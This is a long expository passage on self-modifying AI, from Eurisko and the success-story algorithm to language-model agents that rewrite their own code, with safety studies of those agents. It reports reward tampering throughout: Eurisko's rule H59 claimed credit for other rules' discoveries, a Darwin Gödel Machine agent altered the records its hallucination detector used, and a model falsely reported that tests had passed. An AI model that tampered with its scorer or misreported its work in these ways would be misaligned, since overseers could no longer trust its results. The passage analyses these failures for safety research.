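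For years this produced mostly useless rules. Lenat (1983) explains why in *EURISKO*. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Such changes often work because Lisp is close enough to mathematics. But a heuristic's IF and THEN parts could each be more than a page of code, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually split these parts into many small ones with standard jobs, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. The same simple changes then began to produce usable rules.

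### Two kinds of worth

Eurisko stored its knowledge in *units*, named records made up of *slots*. A unit might describe a number, a weapon, a heuristic or even a kind of slot. Units had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which helped determine how Eurisko used its running time. For example, other things being equal, it tried rules with a higher Worth first.

Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game called Traveller. It has two scores, because Eurisko distinguished between a thing and the unit that describes it. (Slots about the unit itself begin with "My".)

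- *Worth* measured how useful energy guns were to ships. It fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because a ship could buy enough armour to make itself immune, and fleets that relied on the guns kept losing.
- *MyWorth* measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program had spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found nothing much.

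The gun's Worth came from battles that Eurisko could lose, while its MyWorth came from the program's records of its own work.

Eurisko could misinterpret even the results of battles. It detected that the energy gun can't hit anything at long range and inferred that ships probably shouldn't carry many weapons with that limitation. Lenat considered this a good rule, although the gun's main problem was armour.

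In Traveller, players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules. Fleets that Eurisko designed with Lenat's help won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew.

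Lenat was content with this because the aim was to win the tournament, but the same designs would have been useless to anyone who wanted advice on real ships. In a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) warns that a program that experiments only in a simulator is "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". With a simulator based on Newton's physics, it could rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

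### Rules that edited other rules

Eurisko ran in three nested loops. It chose a topic such as games, then a task within that topic, then a rule that might help with the task. After each step it recorded what had happened, including how long the step took. It stored both the rules and the loops as units, so a rule could edit either.

Lenat follows one attempt to improve a rule called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another rule advised generalising anything with such a record, so Eurisko added that task to its list.
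2. A further rule noticed that H12's preliminary test joined several conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed the preliminary test much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than H12.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. One was never to replace AND with OR in a rule's conditions.
5. Most of these new rules were likely to be too extreme, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the one about AND and OR, and a variant of another.

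This seems a sensible way to treat a new rule about rewriting. Edits to the program's ordinary code went worse. Lenat had stored the control loop as units mainly so that Eurisko could improve it, and he admits that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blames the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. (Storing the loop this way did help Eurisko explain what it was doing and notice when it might be stuck.)

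Eurisko also had units for about half of its own Lisp functions. It found that EQ, which checks whether two things are the same object, is a faster but narrower test than EQUAL, which compares their contents. It replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, which occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs. It also overwrote data that Lisp attaches to its basic symbols, which wrecked the environment it was running in. Lenat found it hard to prevent this from happening again.

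Eurisko defined a category for rules that can act on other rules, although Lenat had seen no reason to separate them from the rest. It kept the category because such rules usually take much longer to run on a rule than on an ordinary concept. To test a changed rule, the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts. The category gave no protection, since its members still worked on both rules and ordinary concepts, and other rules could edit them.

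When a user typed a command, Eurisko added it to its task list with very high but not infinite priority. It handled interruptions quickly only because some of its rules told it to, a behavior Lenat calls courtesy and says he did not build in. A rule that rewrote those rules could have made the program ignore its user. Lenat could still edit the units himself without the program's cooperation.

### A rule that claimed credit for others' discoveries

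One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what it did so well. By monitoring it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson identifies this list as the MyCreator slot, which normally names the person or rule that made the unit.

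Lenat doesn't give the formula that passed credit from a discovery to the rules that made it, but a simple one shows the problem. Suppose a rule's worth is the average worth of the discoveries that carry its name. A rule with three discoveries worth 300, 500 and 700 would then get 500, while a rule that makes no discoveries but adds its name to every conjecture worth more than 900 would get more than 900.

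In Everitt and colleagues' terms, H59 tampered with the information the scorer received, as the courier's editor did when it switched off the damage log. It didn't have to change the code that calculated worth. An agent that values its future scores would tamper deliberately, but H59 arose by trial and error, and Eurisko's own ratings then promoted it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes such rules as parasites "capturing the very criterion that scored them".

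Omohundro's argument for goal stability applies to Eurisko only to a limited extent, because no single part of Eurisko evaluated possible futures for the whole program. One of its many rules could gain influence by corrupting the measure of worth that the other rules depended on.

Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could have altered any check that each named discoverer really contributed. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent, and eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

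Lenat doesn't list what the protected code did, or report whether rules later found other ways to gain credit. Protecting the scoring code alone would not have stopped H59, because H59 changed records, not that code. The protected part would also have had to control what could write to the MyCreator slot. For example, the loop that runs the rules can identify which one is running, so it could fill in the name itself and block all other changes. Milawa similarly keeps its record of proved theorems in the part of the kernel that `switch` can't replace.

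Lenat also describes a bug from an experiment he calls ill-advised, in which a rule appeared that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this rule was one of the first Eurisko eliminated. If it had been one of the last, the program could have lost much of what it had learned.

### How good the evidence is

The published evidence for H59 is one paragraph by the program's author, with no record of the run. Johnson's account matches it, except that in his version the rule searched the new concepts for the most valuable ones. This is enough to show that self-crediting can arise without anyone designing it, especially since the mechanism is so simple, but not enough to show how often such rules appeared.

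We can't tell whether Eurisko would have stayed on course if Lenat had left it alone, because he corrected it regularly during the 1,300 hours of computing time it spent on Traveller. After every 12 hours or so, he reviewed the results, removed rules he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, but said neither could have won alone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), citing Schmidhuber's work from 1987, similarly concludes that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user as an outside evaluator.

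Outsiders had doubts about AM too. In a paper on AI methodology, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of an impressive program whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, analysed AM's most celebrated step, from sets to numbers, in *Discovery Systems* (1987). A heuristic called Canonize replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat then named these lists "Numbers". Canonize couldn't work on concepts like those it produced, and AM used it only once. AM manipulated the lists, but much of their meaning came from the person reading the output. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

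Such studies are now easier. In November 2023, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a post by a programmer who uses the name White_Flame, announced that both programs had been found in an archive of Stanford's old files, where they were password-protected until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a copy of Eurisko that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the Lisp system Eurisko was written for. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), which describes reviving a theorem-proving program from 1956, argues that we can't fully understand early AI programs from descriptions alone.

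Rerunning Eurisko could show whether rules like H59 reappear, and what happens when nobody removes them. The instructions for the running copy don't mention H59 or the protected code. Lenat did much of his Eurisko work on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not include the version in which H59 appeared.

### Undoing changes that don't bring faster reward

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, and his colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which lets a learning program change itself and judges the changes without a person. It later undoes any change that wasn't followed by faster reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the algorithm in detail.

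The program's *policy* is everything that determines its next action and that learning can change. Before changing part of its policy, the program saves the old values on a stack, from which it can remove only the top item. Tags on the stack record when each batch of changes began and the total reward up to that point.

From time to time, the system runs a check. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to the present time $t$. Let $t'$ be the time on the top tag and $t''$ the time on the tag below it, or 0 if there is none. The latest changes survive if

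$$\frac{R(t) - R(t')}{t - t'} \;>\; \frac{R(t) - R(t'')}{t - t''},$$

that is, if reward has come in faster since $t'$ than since $t''$. Otherwise the system restores the old values, removes the tag and repeats the test on the next one down. It stops when a batch passes or no tags are left.

Suppose a program changed itself at time 100, when its total reward was 100, and again at time 150, when the total was 190. At time 200 the total is 260, and the system runs a check.

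| Counting from | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 260 | 200 | 1.3 |
| the change at time 100 | 160 | 100 | 1.6 |
| the change at time 150 | 70 | 50 | 1.4 |

The system undoes the later change because 1.4 is less than 1.6, and keeps the earlier one because 1.6 is more than 1.3. A rate of 1.4 is better than the lifetime average, but the program had been earning 1.8 between times 100 and 150.

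A change that passes one check can still be undone later. If reward almost stopped and the total had reached only 290 by time 300, the rate since time 100 would be 0.95, below the overall rate of 0.97, so the system would undo the remaining change too, along with any made after it.

Each rate covers the period up to the present, so an early change gets credit for later improvements that it made possible. That period includes the time the program spends learning, so a slow learning method has to improve results enough to make up for the time it uses.

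### Rollback in a maze

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues put an agent in a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to its left and right were free. It searched for short programs built from instructions such as "go forward until blocked, then turn left", trying more probable programs sooner. Whenever it found a program that reached a goal, it made that program's instructions more probable. The researchers used goals 1 to 4 for the first ten rounds and added another goal after every ten rounds.

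They compared this learner with and without the success-story algorithm, each at its own best learning rate. When the learner kept its probabilities from one set of goals to the next, it took 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. At the end, 996 changes to the probabilities were still in force without the algorithm and 63 with it.

Rollback helped most when the learner had adapted too closely to an old task. After the learner found the shortest program for goal 5, its probabilities favoured that program so strongly that the program for goal 6, which ended with a jump instruction, became hard to find. As time passed without enough reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes, which made jumps more likely again and sped up the search. With the algorithm, the learner also solved every task at every learning rate the researchers tried, whereas a learner without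 it that kept its probabilities throughout succeeded only at small rates.

The method of learning was fixed in the maze experiment, but in another experiment the policy could also change how it changed itself, because one of its instructions could raise the probability of any chosen instruction, including itself. The program had to compute a series of functions, starting with $x + y$ and ending with $(x + y - z)^8$. It learned the last one almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas the researchers estimated that random search would need about $10^{17}$. Of roughly 500,000 self-changes, about 200 were still in force at the end. The experiment had no comparison run without rollback, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from undoing changes and how much from starting with easier tasks.

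The program in that experiment could not have done what H59 did. Its instructions could do arithmetic on its working memory and alter probabilities, but not write to the total reward, the clock or the stack.

The program had some influence over when the checks took place. Schmidhuber and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because reward may take a while to arrive and an early check could undo a good change. They acknowledge that a self-change can therefore delay its own evaluation. In the function experiment, the check came only after five more correct answers, so a change that made correct answers rarer would also have delayed its own check. But no instruction's probability could fall below 0.001, so the program could never rule out the instruction that led to a check.

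### What rollback protects

The success-story algorithm needs no proof and no description of the environment, so it is much easier to build than a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, calls it a simple method "waiting to be re-discovered". Some language-model agents now also return to earlier versions when a change turns out badly. But the algorithm's evidence is weaker than a proof. *Gödel Machines* points out that the algorithm measures only how useful past changes have been and doesn't necessarily favour changes that are provably best.

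The program has only one history to learn from, so it can't separate the effect of a change from everything else that happened. If rewards rise steadily for some outside reason, every change will pass, even those that do nothing or are somewhat harmful. H59 also got credit it hadn't earned, but it did so by altering records. If rewards keep falling whatever the program does, no change will survive, as Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues' statistical certificates avoid this problem by running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

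A more serious limitation is that the algorithm protects the reward it measures, regardless of what that reward represents. Suppose the courier uses the algorithm and scores 20 points a day for its first 100 days, a total of 2,000. Its editor then switches off the damage log, and the score rises to 40 a day. On day 150, with the total at 4,000, the editor happens to switch the log back on, and the score returns to 20 a day. On day 200, with the total at 5,000, the system runs a check.

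Reward has averaged 20 a day since the log came back on, compared with 30 a day since it first went off and 25 a day overall. The algorithm therefore undoes the repair and leaves the log off. It has followed its rule exactly, and nobody has tampered with the total reward, the clock or the stack.

The editor must therefore be unable to change either the total reward or the measurements used to calculate it. If the designers took the damage figure from customers' claims for broken parcels, and the editor had no access to those claims, switching off the log wouldn't raise the score, so the algorithm wouldn't favor that change.

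## Language-model agents that edit their own code

Lenat spent years looking for a way to store Eurisko's rules so that blind changes wouldn't break them. Language models remove much of that difficulty, because they can read a whole program and write a sensible change to it. Since 2023 researchers have used them to build agents that edit their own scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model), usually without changing the model.

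### Five systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, is a short program that uses a language model to improve another program and returns the best result. The researchers then ran it on its own code. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Gödel Agent, from 2024, changes itself by monkey patching, which means replacing functions in a program while it runs, much as users of Black replaced parts of a running interpreter. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from 2025, edits its own code between rounds of benchmark tests.

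*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added an archive of earlier versions, so that a new version can descend from any of them and not just the latest. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended that system so that an agent can also edit the part of itself that decides what to change.

| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed | How a change is accepted | Reported gain |
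|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves programs | The model and the measure of success | The loop measures each candidate and keeps the current version if an attempt fails | The improved program did better than the original on several small tasks |
| Gödel Agent | Its own running code | The model and the test feedback | The agent decides after seeing the feedback | Beat hand-designed agents on reasoning tests |
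| SICA | Its own code | The model, the benchmark and the selection rule | The next round starts from the latest version whose score is close enough to the best | 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the benchmark, the archive and the choice of parents | A version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
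| Hyperagents | All of that, plus the part that proposes changes | The model, the tests and the choice of parents | A version joins the archive if it runs | 0.060 to 0.372 on designing robot rewards, 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |

(SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages.)

Unlike the original Gödel machine, none of these systems needs to prove that a change will help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for instance, might help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, so the researchers try each change and measure the result.

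### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. *Find a weakness.* The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
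3. *Make the edit.* The parent receives its proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. *Test the child.* It attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the best two so far gets another 140.
5. *Store it.* The child joins the archive if it works at all, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

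*Hyperagents* gives a formula for a very similar version of step 1. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the best three agents. Suppose that average is 0.40. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.146, and an agent that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.119. The weak agent is therefore almost as likely to become a parent.

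One useful child replaced the tool for overwriting whole files with a command that replaces a single exact piece of text and fails if the text is missing or appears twice. Many later agents descended from it. The best agent's ancestors also included two that scored lower than their parents. The success-story algorithm would probably have undone those changes, but the archive kept them available.

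The run on SWE-bench took 80 cycles and about two weeks. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. In another with no archive, a single bad edit made later improvements harder. The best agent's scaffold also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain, and the Polyglot results give some idea of how much. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. The improvement on the full benchmark was smaller but still large, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

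### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent follows a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn its test results into a proposal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that if another level were added to improve this procedure, that level would need improving too, and so on without end. A hyperagent therefore contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. As in 3-Lisp, the regress ends in machinery that the program can't change, here an outer loop that chooses parents and scores their children.

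The researchers ran hyperagents on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero because it never gave its verdict in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the two tasks by hand reached 0.590 on paper prediction and 0.348 on reward writing, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

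There is better evidence that the hyperagents improved at making improvements. The researchers froze meta agents from those runs and had each one build a program for grading olympiad mathematics. After 50 attempts, the typical best grader scored 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original meta agent built it. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent, so most of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. But when experienced and new hyperagents could both keep rewriting themselves for 200 cycles, the experienced ones reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, which is also not a significant difference, so experience seems mainly to have given them a head start.

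Some of the hyperagents had given themselves a record of scores across versions and a notes file. According to one note, the last change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions and cut its accuracy to 52%. The next version got stricter criteria.

These agents rewrote nearly everything about how they worked, but not how the researchers scored them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this limits self-improvement but also makes the experiments safer. In preliminary tests, they have let hyperagents modify how parents are chosen, and they suggest that future work could let them modify the evaluation too.

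### A perfect score without the repair

Keeping the scorer out of reach didn't fully protect it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When a conversation grew long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that tests had passed when it had never run them.

The researchers scored each agent on how well it avoided inventing tool results. Their detector relied partly on records that the agent's own code produced, and they hid the detector's code from the agents. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had altered the records that the detector needed, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results without being detected.

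Like the courier's editor and Eurisko's rule H59, this agent tampered with the information the scorer received but did not change the scoring code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents did this more often when they could see the detector's code. Hiding that code helped, but a system that kept the highest-scoring agent would still have chosen the wrong one. The researchers caught the tampering because the archive stores every change and they read the code.

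This demonstration is good evidence that an agent can improve by editing its own scaffold, and that such an agent can learn to fool its scorer. But one case of fooling the detector isn't enough to show how often this happens or which part of the design caused it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in their main runs, which is only mildly reassuring because the benchmarks measured whether the code worked and didn't test for unauthorised actions.

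### A controlled test with permissions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a separate group, studied causes by comparing runs that differed in only one decision. They gave language models small programs that must obtain permission before acting, and asked them to make the programs cheaper to run without breaking any rule. The programs handled four kinds of permission:

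- reading data during a session that someone may revoke
- writing files only inside an allowed folder
- using tools within an approved limit
- acting on a simulated user's consent

Each test is a stream of requests mixed with events that change what is allowed. The test environment computes the correct permissions independently and records what the program does. A program is *unsafe* if it takes any unauthorised action, and *fully correct* only if it takes none and completes all the permitted work, so a program that refuses every request isn't fully correct.

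Every history starts with a correct original program. In each generation, a language model proposes two edited versions, and a selection rule decides which program runs next. The editing model never changes, which leaves out part of what self-improvement usually means but lets the researchers attribute differences between runs to the rules for keeping and editing programs.

#### The cached permission

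Suppose the courier opens customers' parcel lockers and must have permission each time. In the study's units, a full permission check takes 12, looking up the version number of the courier's pass takes 1, and opening the locker takes 1. The original program runs the full check every time, so ten visits to one locker take $10 \times (12 + 1) = 130$.

An edited program checks permission once and stores the answer with the pass's version number. On later visits it only confirms that the number hasn't changed. The first visit takes 14 units of work and the other nine take 2 each, for a total of 32. If every loss of permission changes the version number, the two programs open exactly the same lockers, and the edited one passes every test with less work.

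Then the locker company introduces delegated permission, so the courier's pass now depends on a grant held by the building's manager. If the company withdraws that grant, the courier loses its permission, but the number on its pass doesn't change. The original program then requests permission, gets a refusal and leaves the locker shut, while the edited program opens it.

Neither program's text changed at that moment. The edit had replaced a permission check with a check of something that used to change whenever permission did. The edit would have passed a test for *same function* that covered only the old rules.

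#### What happened after the rules changed

In the first experiment, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 72 histories, 24 each. All the programs had to pass the full set of tests from the start. After four generations, the researchers introduced either delegated permission or a new classification of resources, and gave the editors the new rules and tests.

GPT edited 24 programs, and 22 of them became unsafe. The programs Sonnet edited tended instead to leave permitted work undone, while those Qwen edited stayed correct. Every frozen copy of an original program also stayed correct.

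GPT's failures were easy to repair. When the system edited the current program and tested the results under the new rules, it was running safe programs by the next generation. But when it chose from an archive using scores earned under the old rules, it was still running unsafe programs six generations later in all 22 histories. In 123 of those 132 generations, one of the new proposals would have passed.

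An archive supplies both the program to run and the program to edit next. Applying the new tests only to the program chosen for editing left the same 22 histories unsafe. Applying them to the program chosen to run left none unsafe on those tests, even if the next edit started from an unsafe program. This required about 23% more testing.

#### Old scores in a working archive

The second experiment put the same kind of task into existing search software. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and three Darwin Gödel Machine functions that choose parents, update the archive and compute scores. GPT and Sonnet produced 48 new histories, and the rules changed after eight edits.

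In 22 of the 48 histories, all of them GPT's, the system kept unsafe programs because of their old scores until the run ended at 100 edits. Each of their archives also contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit relied on a cached permission. Its stored score was 0.108, but it would have scored 0 under the new tests. The system kept choosing that program even though correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive.

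When the researchers instead rescored the whole archive, the system switched to the thirteenth program before any new code was written. After 60 edits, all 48 histories with refreshed scores were fully correct on the original tests, compared with 7 of those that kept the old scores.

The researchers also wrote tests that combined events in new ways and did not use them in the search. On these tests, 3 of the 48 refreshed histories were unsafe and 43 were fully correct. One failure came from a program that stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision about request B look current. The original tests did not include this sequence.

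This problem occurred with Sonnet as well as GPT. In a third set of 24 histories, built around an existing program for enforcing permissions, 12 stayed unsafe under old scores, and all 12 were Sonnet's.

#### When every proposal fails

A system can also detect a failure and do nothing about it. If the current program and both new proposals fail the tests, many systems would reject the proposals and keep running the current program, even though it failed too.

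To isolate the choice between keeping the current program and returning to the original, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT and Sonnet each propose repairs to 42 programs that had already failed. All of GPT's repairs were rejected for 6 programs, and all of Sonnet's for 8. In every one of these cases, keeping the current program was unsafe and returning to the original was safe.

Returning to an older program works only if that program passes the current tests. In another experiment, the researchers added a rule that every program in the archive broke, including the original. The safe choice was then to run nothing until a repaired program passed the tests. This took one generation in 23 of the 24 histories and two in the other.

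#### Which program to edit

After a failure, the next edit can start from the failed program or from the original. The researchers gave both versions of the system the same 42 failed programs and the same information about the failures. After six generations, this many were still unsafe:

| Editing model | Starting from the failed program | Starting from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral, GLM and Qwen (42 between them) | 14 | 1 |
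| GPT-5.6 Sol (all 42) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (all 42) | 1 | 0 |

Starting from the original program helped the weaker editors a great deal, especially Qwen, but made almost no difference to the stronger ones. The stronger editors still sometimes needed several generations to find a repair, and a failed program could run in the meantime. For every editor, running the original during the repair kept the failed program from running.

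Some of the repairs were tiny. One failed program kept acting after a user had withdrawn consent, because it checked the scope and expiry of the stored consent but not whether anything had changed since. The repair added one comparison. In a test with two permitted requests and two made after the withdrawal, the failed program asked once and carried out all four, for a total cost of 16 (12 for asking and 4 for acting). The repaired program asked every time and acted twice, for a total cost of 50.

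The pressure to cut costs was evidently part of the problem. In the consent tasks of the main study, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one also made the program cheaper. But some programs became unsafe even when the researchers asked only for clearer code. Useful savings were also possible without failures: with full testing from the start, all 288 histories ended with correct programs that cost 43% less on average to run. (Testing has its own cost, and it outweighs the savings if each version does only a little work.)

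#### How far the results reach

The compared runs shared the same archives, proposals or failed programs, so the selection rules must have caused the differences between them. None of the demonstrations supports a causal conclusion this firmly. The rates are much less likely to carry over to other settings. The researchers chose new rules that a pass's version number doesn't reflect, so 22 out of 24 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary optimisations become unsafe.

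The experiments also assume a correct original program, rules stated by someone outside the system, and tests that apply those rules properly. Real agents may have none of these. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried a similar process on airline and retail conversations from an existing benchmark, six generations of editing didn't make unauthorised actions more common. When four unrelated exchanges separated a customer's withdrawal of permission from the agent's next action, the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 42 of 224 cases before the editing and 40 after it.

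The study shows how a system can keep breaking a rule that everyone involved has stated clearly. It doesn't test whether an agent starts to pursue a different goal.

### Memory, tools and workflow

An agent can change its behaviour without touching its main program, for example by saving notes about past work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what such changes do to safety. (They also tested models that retrain themselves, which changes the weights.)

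A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming tasks and saved the strategies it learned as notes in its memory. With these notes in the prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment compares notes with no notes, so we can't tell whether the strategies caused the change or whether any long text about getting programming done would have had a similar effect.

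In a second memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each set contained a shortcut that had earned good feedback. Several leading models took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time with these cases in memory, and none did without them. Because the researchers wrote the cases to contain a temptation, the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

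A longer simulation came closer to a spontaneous failure. A customer-service agent's safety stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. In between, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began treating refunds as the way to get high ratings. The courier could go wrong in the same way if it learned from customers' ratings and found that vouchers raised them more easily than careful driving did.

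Shao and colleagues had agents built on eight models each make a tool for a harmless job, then gave them a similar but riskier one. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records, where it left ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 standard cases, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This shows that the tools were often insecure, but the study didn't compare these agents with ones that write a new tool for every job, so it doesn't show that reusing tools increased the risk.

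The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious agent refused 7.28% of the time. A prompt to assess each project's safety beforehand raised that rate to 69.0%.

An automatic search improved a coding agent's workflow using only the agent's score on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow made three attempts and picked the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the workflow looks dangerous, but when one attempt was a harmless imitation of malicious software and another was a working version, the selection step tended to choose the more detailed one.

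Simple remedies helped somewhat. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Shao and colleagues relied partly on language models to judge safety, and in the tool tests the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested.

All of these systems improved on a measure that left safety out, and safety declined sharply in the memory and workflow experiments. This is a good reason to retest safety after each change, even one unrelated to safety. But the results measure what the agents would do when asked, and an agent that refuses fewer harmful requests hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal.

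### Trying to measure drift directly

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a Goal Drift Index that would warn of a changing goal during self-improvement. It combines four measures of how far a model's answers have moved from its first ones:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}}$$

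The first measure converts two answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and computes the angle between the lists. The second tracks how recent answers have shifted as a group. The third compares features such as length and number of lines, and the fourth compares how often each word occurs. The researchers set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 from a small set of human-labelled examples.

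The test covered 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. A small model, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers for up to 20 rounds, with feedback after each. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36, below the threshold. The model broke no stated constraints in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by making things up.

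The index measures how much answers change, and a goal can change while the answers barely do. If a model's answer contained the courier's scorer and the next version changed the 5 to a 0, the length, layout and almost every word would stay the same, so the index would barely move. The index would rise if the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one and explained its steps, even if its goal stayed the same. The model also never rewrote itself in these experiments, because the same model received a new prompt each round.

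Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards kept drift under control, but they ran no comparison without the safeguards and write only that unmonitored systems would probably drift more. Their procedure also stops a task once the index passes the threshold, which by itself tends to keep the average low. The paper also contradicts itself on basic facts, giving the number of tasks used to set the threshold as both 6 and 18, and the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

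A better index of this kind would still need a trustworthy starting point. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index measures distance from the first version, so if that version already had the wrong goal, a low reading would mean only that the goal hadn't changed.

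## Goals held in learned weights

An agent that edits only its scaffold leaves its language model unchanged, although the model makes most of the decisions. Suppose the courier's designers replace the worker and the scorer with one language model, trained on records of good and bad delivery days. The model may still weigh broken parcels against deliveries, but no line of code contains the 5. What the model learned is stored in its weights, which are large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 17 million numbers, and a model can have hundreds of such tables. A choice between two routes may depend on most of these numbers.

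The designers can still estimate the penalty by experiment. If the model accepts one more broken parcel for six extra deliveries but not for four, it acts as if the penalty were between 4 and 6. The estimate holds only for trade-offs like the ones they tested. The model might treat damage differently in snow, or when nobody seems to be checking.

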